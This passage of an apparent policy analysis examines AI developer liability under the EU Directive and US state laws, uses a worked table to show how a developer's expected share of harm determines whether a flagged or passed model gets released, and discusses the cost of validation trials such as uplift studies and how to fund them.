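In the EU, the neighbours can claim their 5 million from either the chatbot company or the app firm. If they choose the app firm, it would owe 5 million on top of its own loss of 2 million, and it might have no insurance. It could then try to recover the money from the chatbot company under national law. The chatbot company can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes the neighbours, but those terms might limit what it owes the app firm. The neighbours face less risk than the app firm because they can still pursue the chatbot company if the app firm goes bankrupt. If the chatbot company is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too.

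The company next door cannot recover anything under the Directive. It would have to rely on national negligence rules and show that releasing the chatbot on the basis of a rough score was careless. Evidence that the company that released it had followed its written rules would help the defence.

### How much a company must expect to pay before it acts on a test

The worked example treated the chatbot company as if it bore every cost itself. Suppose instead that holding the model back costs the company 3 units in lost sales and its customers 2 units in lost benefits. A dangerous model still does 100 units of harm, and the company expects to pay a share *s* of it. The chance of danger is 10% without a test, 4% after a pass and 28% after a flag. The company makes more money by releasing the model whenever

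(chance of danger) × 100 × *s* < 3.

| Share of the harm the company expects to pay | Without a test | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11% | Releases | Releases | Releases |
| 11% to 30% | Releases | Releases | Holds |
| 30% to 75% | Holds | Releases | Holds |
| Over 75% | Holds | Holds | Holds |

If a company expects to pay less than about 11% of the losses and cares only about money, it will release the model even after a flag, so the test is useless however accurate it is. In the invented accident, the Directive makes the companies pay half the losses, which is enough for the test to affect the release decision if the chatbot company has to pay. If that company counts on the development risk defence, its expected share drops to zero. In California, the largest penalty is 10% of the losses, just below the threshold. A realistic threat of negligence claims would raise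 the share. If the company thinks the victims have an even chance of recovering their 8 million, it expects to pay 40% of the losses.

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. A company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit will hold back a model that has passed, even though releasing it would be slightly better for society. Customers would then lose the benefit of using the model. This is an argument against making developers pay for all the harm, although it depends on the company being able to pay.

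No company could pay for the worst harms. If a catastrophe costs $40 billion and the developer has $4 billion, the developer can pay at most 10% of that before going bankrupt. Liability therefore has the least effect on the catastrophic risks that the state laws were written for. Companies have other reasons to be cautious, including their reputation and their staff's views. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although no court or regulator seems to have required it to. But legislators can't assume that every developer will do the same.

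### Whether rough tests starve validation research

Finally, rough tests take up time that testers could spend on other work. Apollo Research and other advocates of rigour worry about this, and for a single team the worry is justified. Anthropic's recent releases came just under nine weeks apart on average, or about six a year. If four developers keep up that pace and a government institute spends two weeks on each model, one team is busy for 48 weeks a year and has no time left for an uplift trial.

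The case is weaker for money. Paying participants for the 22,600 laboratory hours in Hong and colleagues' trial would cost about $680,000 at an assumed $30 an hour. Twenty such trials would cost $13.6 million in participants' pay, and perhaps $68 million with staff, equipment and analysis included. If five large developers split that total, each would pay $13.6 million, or about 0.7% of annual revenue for a company the size of the chatbot company. The $400,000 that METR used in its Hugging Face investigation was in credits for AI models, which can't pay novices to work in a laboratory, so cancelling that work would not have produced a trial.

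Validation is underfunded mainly because few companies want to pay for it. A rough test helps a developer release a model on time, whereas a published uplift trial may weaken the development risk defence for every company, and rivals benefit from its results without paying. Ho and colleagues see strong incentives for private companies to evaluate too little, and name independence and resources as the central institutional problems. If companies stopped running rough tests, they would probably spend most of the savings on something other than validation.

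Rough tests also give validation researchers something to check, as SWE-bench and Apollo Research's early scheming tests did. An institute that ran no rough tests would have more time but fewer leads on what to validate.

A legislature could fund validation through a fee on large developers. Illinois already charges each of them a share of the cost of administering its law. That fee doesn't fund research, but another state could add the cost of uplift trials to a similar charge. No large developer could then avoid the cost by leaving the trials to its rivals.

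An institute can also protect the time by testing in tiers, as the UK AI Security Institute did in a pilot. Suppose the busy team gives all 24 models a light four-day test, then gives a two-week round only to the eight that look most worrying. That takes about 35 weeks instead of 48. The 13 weeks left over are enough for the eight weeks of laboratory work in a trial like Hong and colleagues', if someone else recruits the novices and the analysis can run into the following year.
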